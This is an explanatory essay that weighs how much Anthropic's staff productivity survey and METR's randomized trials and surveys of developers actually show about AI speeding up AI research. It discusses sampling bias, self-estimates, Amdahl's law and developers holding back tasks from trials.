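# How much AI developers' studies of their own productivity prove

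## What a claim of acceleration says and what would show it

Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies use their own AI models to write and test code, run experiments and analyse the results, and part of that work goes into building the next model. The companies publish figures on how much this helps their staff. Journalists, forecasters and the companies themselves cite these figures as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and development (R&D).

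Three figures about Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sound alike but measure different things. Anthropic (2025) surveyed its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that Claude had made them 50% more productive. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate comes from outside Anthropic but relies on the company's internal data.

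The 50% is the workers' opinion of their own output. The 80% is the share of code that Claude wrote, which doesn't measure speed. An engineer who spends as long instructing Claude and checking its code as she once spent typing produces the same amount in the same time, even though Claude wrote most of it. The doubling refers to how fast the models' test scores rise. Any one of these figures could be right even if the other two were wrong.

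The differences matter because people act on such figures. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, describes as a doubling of the pace of R&D. In April 2026 the company said it was "well short of" a doubling. By November Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Yet when Anthropic judged in February whether its models could automate research, it relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

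Forecasters rely on the same numbers. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that a new model, Mythos Preview, made them about 4x as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a gain of that size, if real, would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks grow. He added that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

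### From a faster task to faster progress

A gain from AI can show up at four levels: the time one task takes, a worker's output over a week or a quarter, the whole firm's output, and the rate at which the firm's models improve. Researchers express the change in task time as a speedup, the time without AI divided by the time with it, so 2x means half the time. Strictly, acceleration is a rise in the rate at which models improve. A gain at one level can lead to a smaller gain, or none, at the next.

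Some of the loss occurs because people do not spend the time they save on equally useful work. When METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers, the median answer was a 3x change in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x change in the value of the work. This value uplift is smaller than the speedup when AI makes it quick to do things that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa gives two examples from METR, a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. A person may do such a job 20x faster than by hand and gain very little.

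The working week also includes tasks that AI barely speeds up. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, these tasks limit how much faster the whole week's work can go. If a share p of the original time goes to work that AI makes s times faster, the whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding 4x faster. The 20 hours of coding shrink to 5 and the other 20 hours stay the same, so the week's work takes 25 hours, a speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6x. If coding became 10x faster, the total speedup would be 1.8x, and if coding took no time at all, it would be 2x.

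The law assumes that the researcher still needs code and other work in the old proportions. She might instead shift toward what has become cheap, and run several quick experiments where she once thought hard about one. Kwa models this with a formula from economics, U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)). Here U is the gain in the researcher's total output, β the share of time that went to coding before AI, g the speedup on coding, and σ (the elasticity of substitution) the ease with which one kind of work replaces the other. At σ = 0 the formula turns into Amdahl's law. For the researcher above, with β = 0.5 and g = 4, it gives:

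| σ | Code and other work | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither can replace the other | 1.6x |
| 0.5 | Replacement is hard | 1.8x |
| 1 | Replacement is moderately easy | 2.0x |
| 2 | Replacement is easy | 2.5x |

So the same coding speedup fits a wide range of gains for the researcher. Kwa argues against the top row of the table, where neither kind of work can replace the other. If other work were a strict limit, a researcher with no use for surplus code could at most double her code output, but Anthropic's merged code per person had risen 8x by the second quarter of 2026. The argument fails to the extent that people write code that serves no purpose.

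Colleagues limit each other much as tasks do. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once staff began producing more code with Claude, and that employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A commenter on Kwa's post described a milder version, in which a team tests more product ideas, more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. These are anecdotes, but they show how every worker in a firm could truthfully report a large gain while the firm delivered only a little more.

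An AI developer's progress depends on computing power as well as people, since experiments and training runs need chips. Kwa borrows an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, that the R&D speedup is roughly the labour speedup to the power 0.55 times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. From Anthropic's 8x rise in code, Kwa infers that researchers produce about 2.8x as much, which gives an R&D speedup of about 1.8x from labour alone. All three numbers can be true of the same company in the same quarter, but the conversions between them are rough. Kwa based the half-and-half split of researchers' time on what people he asked found reasonable, the exponents are one forecaster's estimate, and others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

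The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a wider gap, found in METR's later assessment. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12x as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving about 2x as fast as a year earlier. Part of the gap comes from the different baselines, because the staff compared themselves with having no AI, while the company already used some AI in the earlier period METR used for comparison.

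Outsiders can measure the rate of improvement without asking anyone to rate their own productivity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, fits eight curves to models' scores over time, starting with a straight line for constant progress, and checks which fits best. It also prepares the data in several ways, one of which keeps a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. An upward bend in the curve shows that progress sped up, but not whether AI, more chips or better ideas from people caused the change.

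### How far a result should move an opinion

How much a published figure should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the company would be to publish such a figure if the claimed gain were real than if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief, a person multiplies the odds she gave the claim beforehand by this ratio to get her new odds.

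As an invented example, suppose a company claims that its AI makes its staff at least 1.5x faster. If the claim is true, the company publishes a favourable staff survey with probability 0.9. If it is false, the probability is still 0.6, because enthusiastic staff overrate the tool and the company likes the answer. The survey is therefore 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true, and it moves a reader from 50% to 60% confidence in the claim. A test that looks good with probability 0.9 if the gain is real and 0.1 if it is not is 9 times as likely to look good if the gain is real, and a good result would move the same reader to 90%. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach 27% after the survey and 69% after the test. The test is stronger evidence only because it is less likely to look good when the gain is not real.

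A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence for the claim. With these numbers, the absence of a survey would count against it, because the ratio would be 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which lowers an even chance to 20%. Five independent surveys with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise an even chance to 88%. But when one employer surveys the same staff five times, the later surveys add little because they share whatever bias affected the first.

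METR (2026) made this kind of judgment, without numbers, when it reviewed Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. It concluded that the results provide "little evidence about the level of overall risk", citing the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and earlier research showing that people's answers to similar surveys are badly calibrated. A company's admission that its results are weak can be stronger evidence than a claim that favors it. Anthropic calls its own count of 8x as much code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and a company that wanted only to impress would have little reason to write that.

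A test has a high ratio when it gives a good estimate of the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have produced in the same period without the AI tool. Nobody can observe this directly. Last year's output is a poor stand-in, because in a year a company also hires people, buys chips and changes projects. A control group without the tool gives a better estimate, provided that its people or tasks are comparable to those with the tool. A randomized trial assigns the tool to people or tasks by chance, which tends to even out differences in skill, enthusiasm and difficulty. METR ran such a trial in 2025 with 16 software developers and 246 tasks. According to the abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had lengthened it by 19%. AI tools have improved greatly since then,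 so the slowdown is no guide to present speeds, but the trial does show that developers can believe a tool sped them up when it slowed them down.

Company figures tend to fall short of that standard in five ways. The staff are unrepresentative because they get new tools early and have unusual experience with them. Most figures come without a control group, so nobody can separate the effect of AI from the effects of new colleagues, more chips or a different mix of work. Many figures are workers' own estimates rather than measurements. Companies can also publish favorable measures and withhold the others. Finally, they have a commercial incentive to report benefits from AI because they sell the tools; Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its 80% figure while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

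These weaknesses can also make a figure too low. When METR (2026) ran a later trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This kept the tasks on which AI would have helped most out of the trial, so METR thinks its estimate is probably too low. A company's own account can also err on the low side. METR read both the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026 and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

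## Anthropic's 2025 survey of its own engineers

The 50% productivity gain comes from a study that Anthropic ran in August 2025 and published that December. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run code. The best models staff had then were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Much stronger models have come out since, so the study can't show how much AI helps Anthropic's staff today. It is still a good test of how much a staff survey can prove about productivity gains, because Anthropic published the questionnaire and a frank list of limitations.

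Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They put their average productivity gain at 50%, up from 20% a year earlier, and 14% said Claude had more than doubled their output. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Yet more than half thought they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. Apart from the survey, Anthropic counted 67% more merged pull requests (changes accepted into a team's shared code) per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code.

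The figures for usage and productivity are at least compatible. If Claude plays a part in 59% of an engineer's week, and the whole week's work would take 1.5 weeks without Claude, then the Claude-assisted part would take 1.09 weeks without it instead of 0.59, or about 1.85 times as long. This assumes the other 41% takes the same time either way. That is a believable gain for people who still check most of what Claude writes, but an engineer who consistently overrates Claude could also give compatible answers.

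### Who answered, and what they could answer

Anthropic recruited people in two ways. It posted the survey in several channels on Slack, its internal messaging service, and got 68 responses. It also picked 20 teams from the organisation chart and messaged 5 to 10 people on each. Of the 207 people messaged, 64 (31%) replied. The response rate for the Slack posts can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many people saw them. For the interviews, Anthropic took the first 53 people who responded, who may well have been the keenest.

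Anthropic acknowledges that people who are especially engaged with Claude, or who have strong opinions about it, were probably more likely to take part. This could have a large effect on the results. In an invented example where the 31% who replied to a message gained 50% in productivity and the other 69% gained 20%, the average for everyone messaged would be 29%. The people who didn't reply may equally have been the heaviest users, too busy to fill in a form, and nobody can tell without their answers.

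The answers were not anonymous. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asks for the respondent's name, team and start date. Employees were therefore telling their employer, under their own names, how useful its main product is. Anthropic says this may have inflated the positive answers.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a 2026 case study of what engineers get for their spending on AI, describes a survey that another company ran differently. It was anonymous, and the invitation also asked sceptics of AI to take part. The 412 respondents made up 15.8% of employees. Among them, 3% used none of the AI tools the company paid for, which matched the share in the whole company, so the volunteers resembled their colleagues at least in that respect. Respondents estimated the hours they had saved in the past week, and could enter a negative number if a tool had slowed them down.

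Anthropic's productivity question offered one answer for getting less done, one for no significant change, and six for getting more done, in steps of 20 percentage points. Respondents whom Claude had slowed down therefore could not say by how much. Where the survey asked about time spent on each kind of task, it included a reminder that less time meant "more productive". The highest answer on the productivity question was anything above 100%, so whoever calculated the average had to choose a number for the 14% who picked it. Counting them at 200% instead of 100% raises the average by 14 percentage points.

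Anthropic got its August 2024 figures by asking people in August 2025 to think back 12 months, and it warns that memory may have distorted their answers. Someone who feels that AI has transformed their job may remember their earlier work as slower than it was, which would exaggerate the rise from 20% to 50%.

Many respondents may not have worked at Anthropic a year earlier. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that the company had 1,178 employees in the third quarter of 2024 and 2,467 a year later. If that is right, at least 52% of the staff had joined in the meantime. If the respondents were typical, about half of them were comparing their work at Anthropic with a job somewhere else. Anthropic also asked about "Claude/other AI tools" for the earlier date but only about Claude for the present.

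Some evidence suggests that people remember their old impressions fairly well. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, close to what a different group of developers had believed about themselves during METR's trial at around that time. But those developers were wrong about their speed, so an accurate memory of an impression doesn't establish the gain.

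### Why Anthropic's staff are unlike other developers

Anthropic's engineers get new models before customers do and can question the people who built them. Anthropic pays only what it costs to run Claude, rather than the customer price, so its staff have less reason to limit their use. The engineers' pay and prospects also depend on Claude's success. Anthropic describes its staff as privileged early adopters and says the findings probably don't apply to other organisations.

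They are probably also better at using the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people with more expertise in the subject of a session got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. Job title mattered much less, and on coding tasks people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. So an Anthropic engineer's advantage over an engineer elsewhere probably comes from deep knowledge of her own field, which a customer would not gain by buying the same tool.

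Other groups of developers report much smaller time savings. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) covers 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant. Of these, 86% were satisfied with it, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour. The tool and the questions also differed from those in Anthropic's survey, so differences between the two groups of staff can't explain the whole gap. The result does show that developers can be satisfied with an assistant and still report that it saves them little time.

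Even within a single survey, answers vary between groups of respondents. In METR's survey, people who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains, and METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about its earlier research on overestimation and adjusted for it. If so, people who had never heard of that research would report larger gains even if their real gains were the same.

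Anthropic's engineers and researchers are the wrong sample for showing that an ordinary software company should expect the same 50% from Claude. They are the right people to ask whether AI speeds up research at AI companies, though it is still uncertain whether these 132 resemble their colleagues and whether what they get done leads to better models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a much lower figure for the second of these. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from "maybe 5%" six months earlier. The 5% refers to about August 2025, when his staff reported 50%. Some gap is expected, but this one is wider than the usual conversion would produce. Under Greenblatt's rough rule, in which labour counts to the power 0.55, a real 50% rise in everyone's output would speed up R&D by about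 25%, while a 5% speedup corresponds to a rise in output of only about 9%. Amodei was guessing, and the exponent is rough too, but he had a strong commercial incentive to give a high figure.

### Work that nobody would have done without Claude

Part of the gap may come from work that no one would have done without Claude, which respondents put at 27% of their work with it. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, and experiments that would have taken too much effort to run by hand.

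It would be a mistake to add the 27% to the 50%. Respondents were estimating how much more they got done in the same time, and the dashboards are presumably part of the "more". Anyone who doubts that the extra work is worth much should take some of it away instead. Claude played a part in 59% of the work, so the extra work comes to 27% of 59%, or about 16% of everything respondents did. If an engineer's output was 100 units without AI and is 150 with it, about 24 of those units are extra work. The other 126 are things she would have wanted done anyway. Her gain in value then depends on what a unit of extra work is worth:

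| Worth of extra work, compared with ordinary work | Gain in value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% |
| A fifth as much | 31% |
| Half as much | 38% |
| The same | 50% |

The calculation takes the staff's answers at face value, applies averages to one imaginary person and assumes that people meant shares of output, when some may have been thinking of hours. The 27% is also imprecise, because respondents chose from bands 20 points wide. If Anthropic used the middle of each band, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. The share can also vary a lot between people. METR (2026) analyzed its own staff's Claude Code transcripts and found that, of eight pull requests by one employee, 3.5 were work the person would not have done without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken by hand. One person's eight pull requests can't correct Anthropic's figure,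 but they suggest that 27% may not be typical.

Economic theory limits how much such work can be worth. Suppose a job takes 40 hours by hand and one hour with Claude. If an engineer sensibly left it undone before, she must have thought it worth less than 40 hours of her other work. If she does it now, it must be worth at least the hour she gives up. Its value is therefore between one and 40 hours, and a report that Claude "saved" her 39 hours is close to the top of that range. Kwa applies the same lower limit to work at METR. People there mostly get less than a 25x speedup on such work, so each hour of manual effort that AI replaces must be worth at least 4% of an hour spent on their core code.

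METR (2026), in a note on how people change their tasks in response to AI, uses this reasoning to define three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster a worker could now do the tasks she did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer her current tasks would take without AI. Value uplift lies between the two.

In METR's more extreme example, an engineer works eight hours a day. A document takes her an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI. The value of her day is the square root of documents times pull requests, so she does best by spending four hours on each kind of work. Before AI she produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and with AI she produces 4 of each. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a gain of 67%. The new day's work would take 24 hours by hand instead of 8, a gain of 200%. The value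 of her day rises 124%, from √3.2 to √16. She could truthfully report any of these three gains, depending on how she understood the question.

The order holds because, with AI, the engineer could repeat her old day and have time left over, so she gains at least what she saves on the old tasks. Without AI she would never have chosen the new mix of tasks, so the time it would take by hand exaggerates her gain. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the result assuming that doubling every kind of output doubles its value. The proof also assumes that she knows how much AI helps with each task and chooses her tasks to get the most value. People who hand work to Claude because they enjoy doing so, or because they overrate Claude, don't meet these conditions.

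The upper limit can be far above the actual gain in value. Cunningham and Whitfill call tasks that a person does only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks", and show that uplift on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any factor. One of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, but he had never thought the apps worth the effort before, which suggests that he didn't gain much. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys are thinking of the new tasks when they estimate their gains. If so, the 50% is an upper limit on their gain in value, even if every estimate was accurate.

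Some of the extra work may be very valuable. The Anthropic team that handles pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, used Claude Code mainly to build new features, and Anthropic says that much of this consisted of running extra experiments. If one of those experiments found a better way to train the next model, it could be more valuable than weeks of ordinary coding. Two software practitioners writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly accept that some of the 27% is valuable, such as prototypes that inform real decisions, but they point out that some of it is work nobody had thought important enough to do. Claude can write it with very little human effort, but colleagues still have to review, test and maintain it. If that takes enough of their time, the extra work does more harm than good, and the true gain is below the first row of the table.

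### What the usage records can confirm

The 200,000 transcripts don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. Anthropic compared transcripts from February 2025 with others from August. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Average task difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The share of sessions spent on new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. The mix of tasks roughly matched what respondents said they used Claude for.

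So the transcripts support the staff's account of how they use Claude. They can't confirm the 50%, because they record only work done with Claude and don't show how long the same person would have taken without it. They also don't show that the total amount of work went up. Anthropic's sampling method reveals only changes in proportion, so feature work could more than double its share while the number of finished features stayed the same. The transcripts do offer a partial check on the 27%. Anthropic classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as small fixes of the kind people usually put off. This confirms that some extra work exists, but the category is too narrow to test the larger number.

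METR has tried to estimate time savings from such records. In the same analysis of its staff's transcripts, a language model read 5,305 sessions from seven employees and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each job by hand. Dividing those estimates by the time the employees actually spent gave savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, on a sample of only 34. METR regards the results as a loose upper limit, partly because people bring Claude the jobs that suit it and the rest don't appear in the record. The method still has no control group, and it relies on a model's guess, instead of the worker's, about how long the work would have taken without AI.

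Anthropic offers the 67% rise in merged pull requests as rough corroboration of the 50%. Counts of code have their own problems, and these two numbers also measure different changes. The 50% is relative to working without Claude, while the 67% is relative to the period before Claude Code, when many engineers were already using AI. Staff recalled already getting 20% more done a year before the survey, and going from 1.2 to 1.5 times the output without AI is a rise of 25%, well short of 67%. New colleagues, better models or engineers splitting their work into smaller changes could explain some of the difference. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* also cited the 67% rise to launch a product feature, while conceding that pull requests are an incomplete measure.

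### Findings that did not suit the company

The best argument for the study is that Anthropic published much that a marketing department would have left out. Some respondents spent significantly more time on tasks with Claude because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. Anthropic could not say what people did with the time they saved. Interviewees worried about losing the skills they need to check Claude's work, and some said that junior colleagues now came to them with fewer questions. These admissions make the account of daily use more believable. They do less to support the 50% gain, because the people who described the drawbacks may still have overestimated it.

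Anthropic also cited METR's 2025 trial as evidence against its own result. It argued that the conditions that slowed METR's developers, such as large codebases they already knew well, closely match the tasks its own staff prefer not to give to Claude. Consistent with this, one interviewee said that Claude starts without the engineer's knowledge of the team's code, so the engineer does the job by hand rather than spend time perfecting a prompt. The hypothesis is reasonable, and a trial could have tested it by having engineers choose tasks for Claude and then randomly assigning some of those tasks to be done by hand.

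In his interview with Patel, Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic is under so much commercial pressure that it has "zero time" for tools that only feel productive, and that it sees the results every few months when it launches a model. Patel replied that the leading companies keep overtaking one another, which would be odd if the company with the best coding model got a large boost from it. Amodei answered that the boost had been too small to notice until recently and that the advantage was now growing. His answer fits the 5% he had just given for the previous August better than it fits the 50% his staff reported that month.

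## METR's trials of whether developers know how much AI speeds them up

Amodei's 5% and his staff's 50% are both opinions about the same month, and asking more people would only add more opinions. Testing how well people judge their own speed requires comparing their estimates with measured times. METR did this in early 2025 with developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial.

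### How the 2025 trial worked

METR looked for regular contributors to large, established projects. It chose about 20 with a long record on their project from the 51 who filled in a form, and 16 took part after a few dropped out. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. For each job, METR flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens,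 submitted the finished code for a colleague to review, made the changes the reviewer asked for and reported how long they had worked. They finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

The developers described each job before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a job. Studies that count lines of code or merged changes lack this protection, since a developer with AI may write longer code for the same purpose or split one change into three.

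The forecasts had a use too. By chance, the jobs with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take by hand (116 minutes on average, against 106). A plain comparison of average times would have shown AI adding 34%. To correct for difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

T is the time a job took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The F term adjusts for how hard the job was, and e^β is the time with AI divided by the time without it. That ratio was 1.19, so jobs took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

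The table below compares that result with the developers' own estimates and with predictions by outside experts. METR told the experts about the projects and the developers, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The developers, before the work | 24% less |
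| The developers, after the work | 20% less |
| Measured time | 19% more |

In terms of speedup, the developers thought they had worked at 1.25x when they had worked at about 0.84x.

### What the developers got wrong

The developers knew how long they had worked. On the jobs with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the times they reported and 25% by the length of the recordings. They also had a fair idea in advance of which jobs would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which is what people have to estimate in a staff survey on productivity.

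Even in that trial, developers could roughly tell which jobs suited AI better, though they overestimated the savings throughout. AI did not slow them down on jobs where they had forecast time savings of a third or more, and the slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving grew. Becker and colleagues warn that these subgroups are too small for firm conclusions. If the pattern is general, a company survey may show fairly well which kinds of work gain most from AI but be badly wrong about the size of the gain.

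Nobody knows why the developers overestimated AI. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, told IBM's Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the work did not fully answer the question. METR staff labelled 143 hours of the trial's recordings in steps of about ten seconds, and 84 of those hours were good enough to analyse. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. Yet 69% kept using Cursor after the study, and some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster.

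### Sixteen people on code they knew well

The sample is small, and the slowdown is only just distinguishable from zero. The interval starts at 2%, and a calculation that also allows for chance in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider one. But the gap between the developers' belief and the measured result is much larger than the slowdown. Their belief that they had saved 20% was wrong by 22 points if the true effect was only 2% more time, and by 59 points if it was at the upper end of the interval.

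Becker and colleagues also tested whether flaws in the trial could have produced the result. In 54 recordings, they found three jobs in which someone had used AI against the rules. Among developers who finished every job they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%. Hourly pay gives people no reason to hurry, but METR paid the same rate whether or not a job allowed AI.

A better objection is that METR's developers already knew their code well. AI slowed them more on the types of task they knew well. One developer, using a feature of the Git version-control software for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. In earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues cite, developers did short set exercises 21% and 56% faster with AI. One of these exercises was to write a basic web server from scratch. Someone starting a new project could well have gained from the same tools that slowed METR's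 developers.

That limits how far the 19% applies to other work, but it doesn't explain the developers' mistaken belief. They had spent five years on the same code, so they should have known better than almost anyone how long a job took by hand. If they couldn't tell whether AI was helping, someone working in unfamiliar code should find it even harder.

Lack of practice with the tool may also have mattered, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The trial found no clear improvement during developers' first 50 hours with it. One developer with more than 50 hours appeared to work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice helps. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down. With both included, the advantage of long practice falls to roughly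 zero, though two developers are too few to draw a conclusion from.

### Why the follow-up gave an unreliable answer

The models in the 2025 trial are long out of date, and METR expected early on that the result would not last. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. Ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again chose at random whether to allow AI on each.

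The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. At face value, AI went from slowing the returning developers down to saving them time within a year, but both intervals include no effect.

METR (2026) doubts these numbers because people had become unwilling to work without AI. More developers declined to join a study that required them to do half their work by hand. One participant in the first trial had already expressed this reluctance when it ended. Many of those who joined the second trial held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

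Random assignment cannot correct for developers choosing which tasks to submit, because it happens after they choose. It makes the comparison fair among the submitted tasks but gives no information about the rest.

A small invented example shows the size of the error. A developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six ordinary tasks take 95 minutes each, and four tasks that suit AI take 20 minutes each. If she submits all ten, the trial finds the true average saving (leaving aside chance variation). If she keeps back tasks that suit AI, the estimate drops:

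| Tasks she submits | Average by hand | Average with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 minutes | 65 minutes | 35% |
| Six ordinary, two that suit AI | 100 minutes | 76 minutes | 24% |
| Six ordinary only | 100 minutes | 95 minutes | 5% |

AI is equally useful to her in all three rows. The trial in the last row would find the same 5% saving whether AI made no difference to the four missing tasks or cut them to a minute each. A small measured saving is therefore weak evidence that the real saving is small.

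In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. Across all of METR's published data, TFD found a time saving of about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones with the best results, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose values that favour large savings and does not offer the 20% as a best guess.

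This estimate may be too high, because half is probably too large a share to treat as missing. The 30% to 50% of developers who held back tasks still submitted others, and METR thinks selection affects only a minority of tasks and developers. The estimate may also be too low, because TFD could extrapolate only from savings that appear in the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90%, which is far outside that range.

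One such task can save more time than all the others combined. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks of 2 hours each, on which AI saves 6%, and holds back one that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. The ten tasks together would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of 50%, but the trial would measure a saving of only 6%. Even if she submitted the long task, METR's equation would give a saving of only about 25%, because it counts every task equally, regardless of length.

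Whether 50% is right depends on whether she would have spent 20 hours on that task without AI. If she would have, AI gave her 18 hours for other work. If she would have left it undone, it is one of Cunningham and Whitfill's "Cadillac tasks", and she gained less than 18 hours. Some developers told METR that they now choose different tasks because of what AI does well, so the problem probably affects work outside the trial too.

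The second trial had other faults. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some of the refusals may have been about money. One developer finished none of the tasks to be done without AI. If people abandon the most tedious of those tasks, the ones they finish are easier than average, which again makes AI look less useful. Some developers' work differed in quality when they used AI, such as by including more tests or documentation, so the two sets of tasks were not quite the same. Others ran an AI agent on one task while doing something else and could not say how long the first task had taken.

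METR believes, mainly from talking to participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It describes its data as "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". The comparison between trials is also weak because only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, and those willing to work without AI again may be the ones who gained least from it.

### What 349 workers told METR

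A survey can reach people who would refuse such a trial, because they don't have to give up AI to answer it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median reported gain was 3x in speed but 1.4x to 2x in value, depending on the question.

METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. METR designed the months and fraction questions to give roughly matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. It also expected the copies question to produce larger answers than the months question, since several people can't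 divide up a job perfectly, but saw no clear sign of this. The median ranged from 1.4x to 2x depending on the wording, so a single question in a company survey can't measure the gain very precisely.

About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while METR's own staff and their contacts replied far more often, so the respondents were not representative of the profession. METR paid about 70% of respondents, $200 on average. As in Anthropic's survey, people with strong views about AI were probably more likely to answer. The survey therefore probably overstates the gain from AI, while the second trial probably understates it because it lost the keenest users. Together they leave a very wide range for the true gain.

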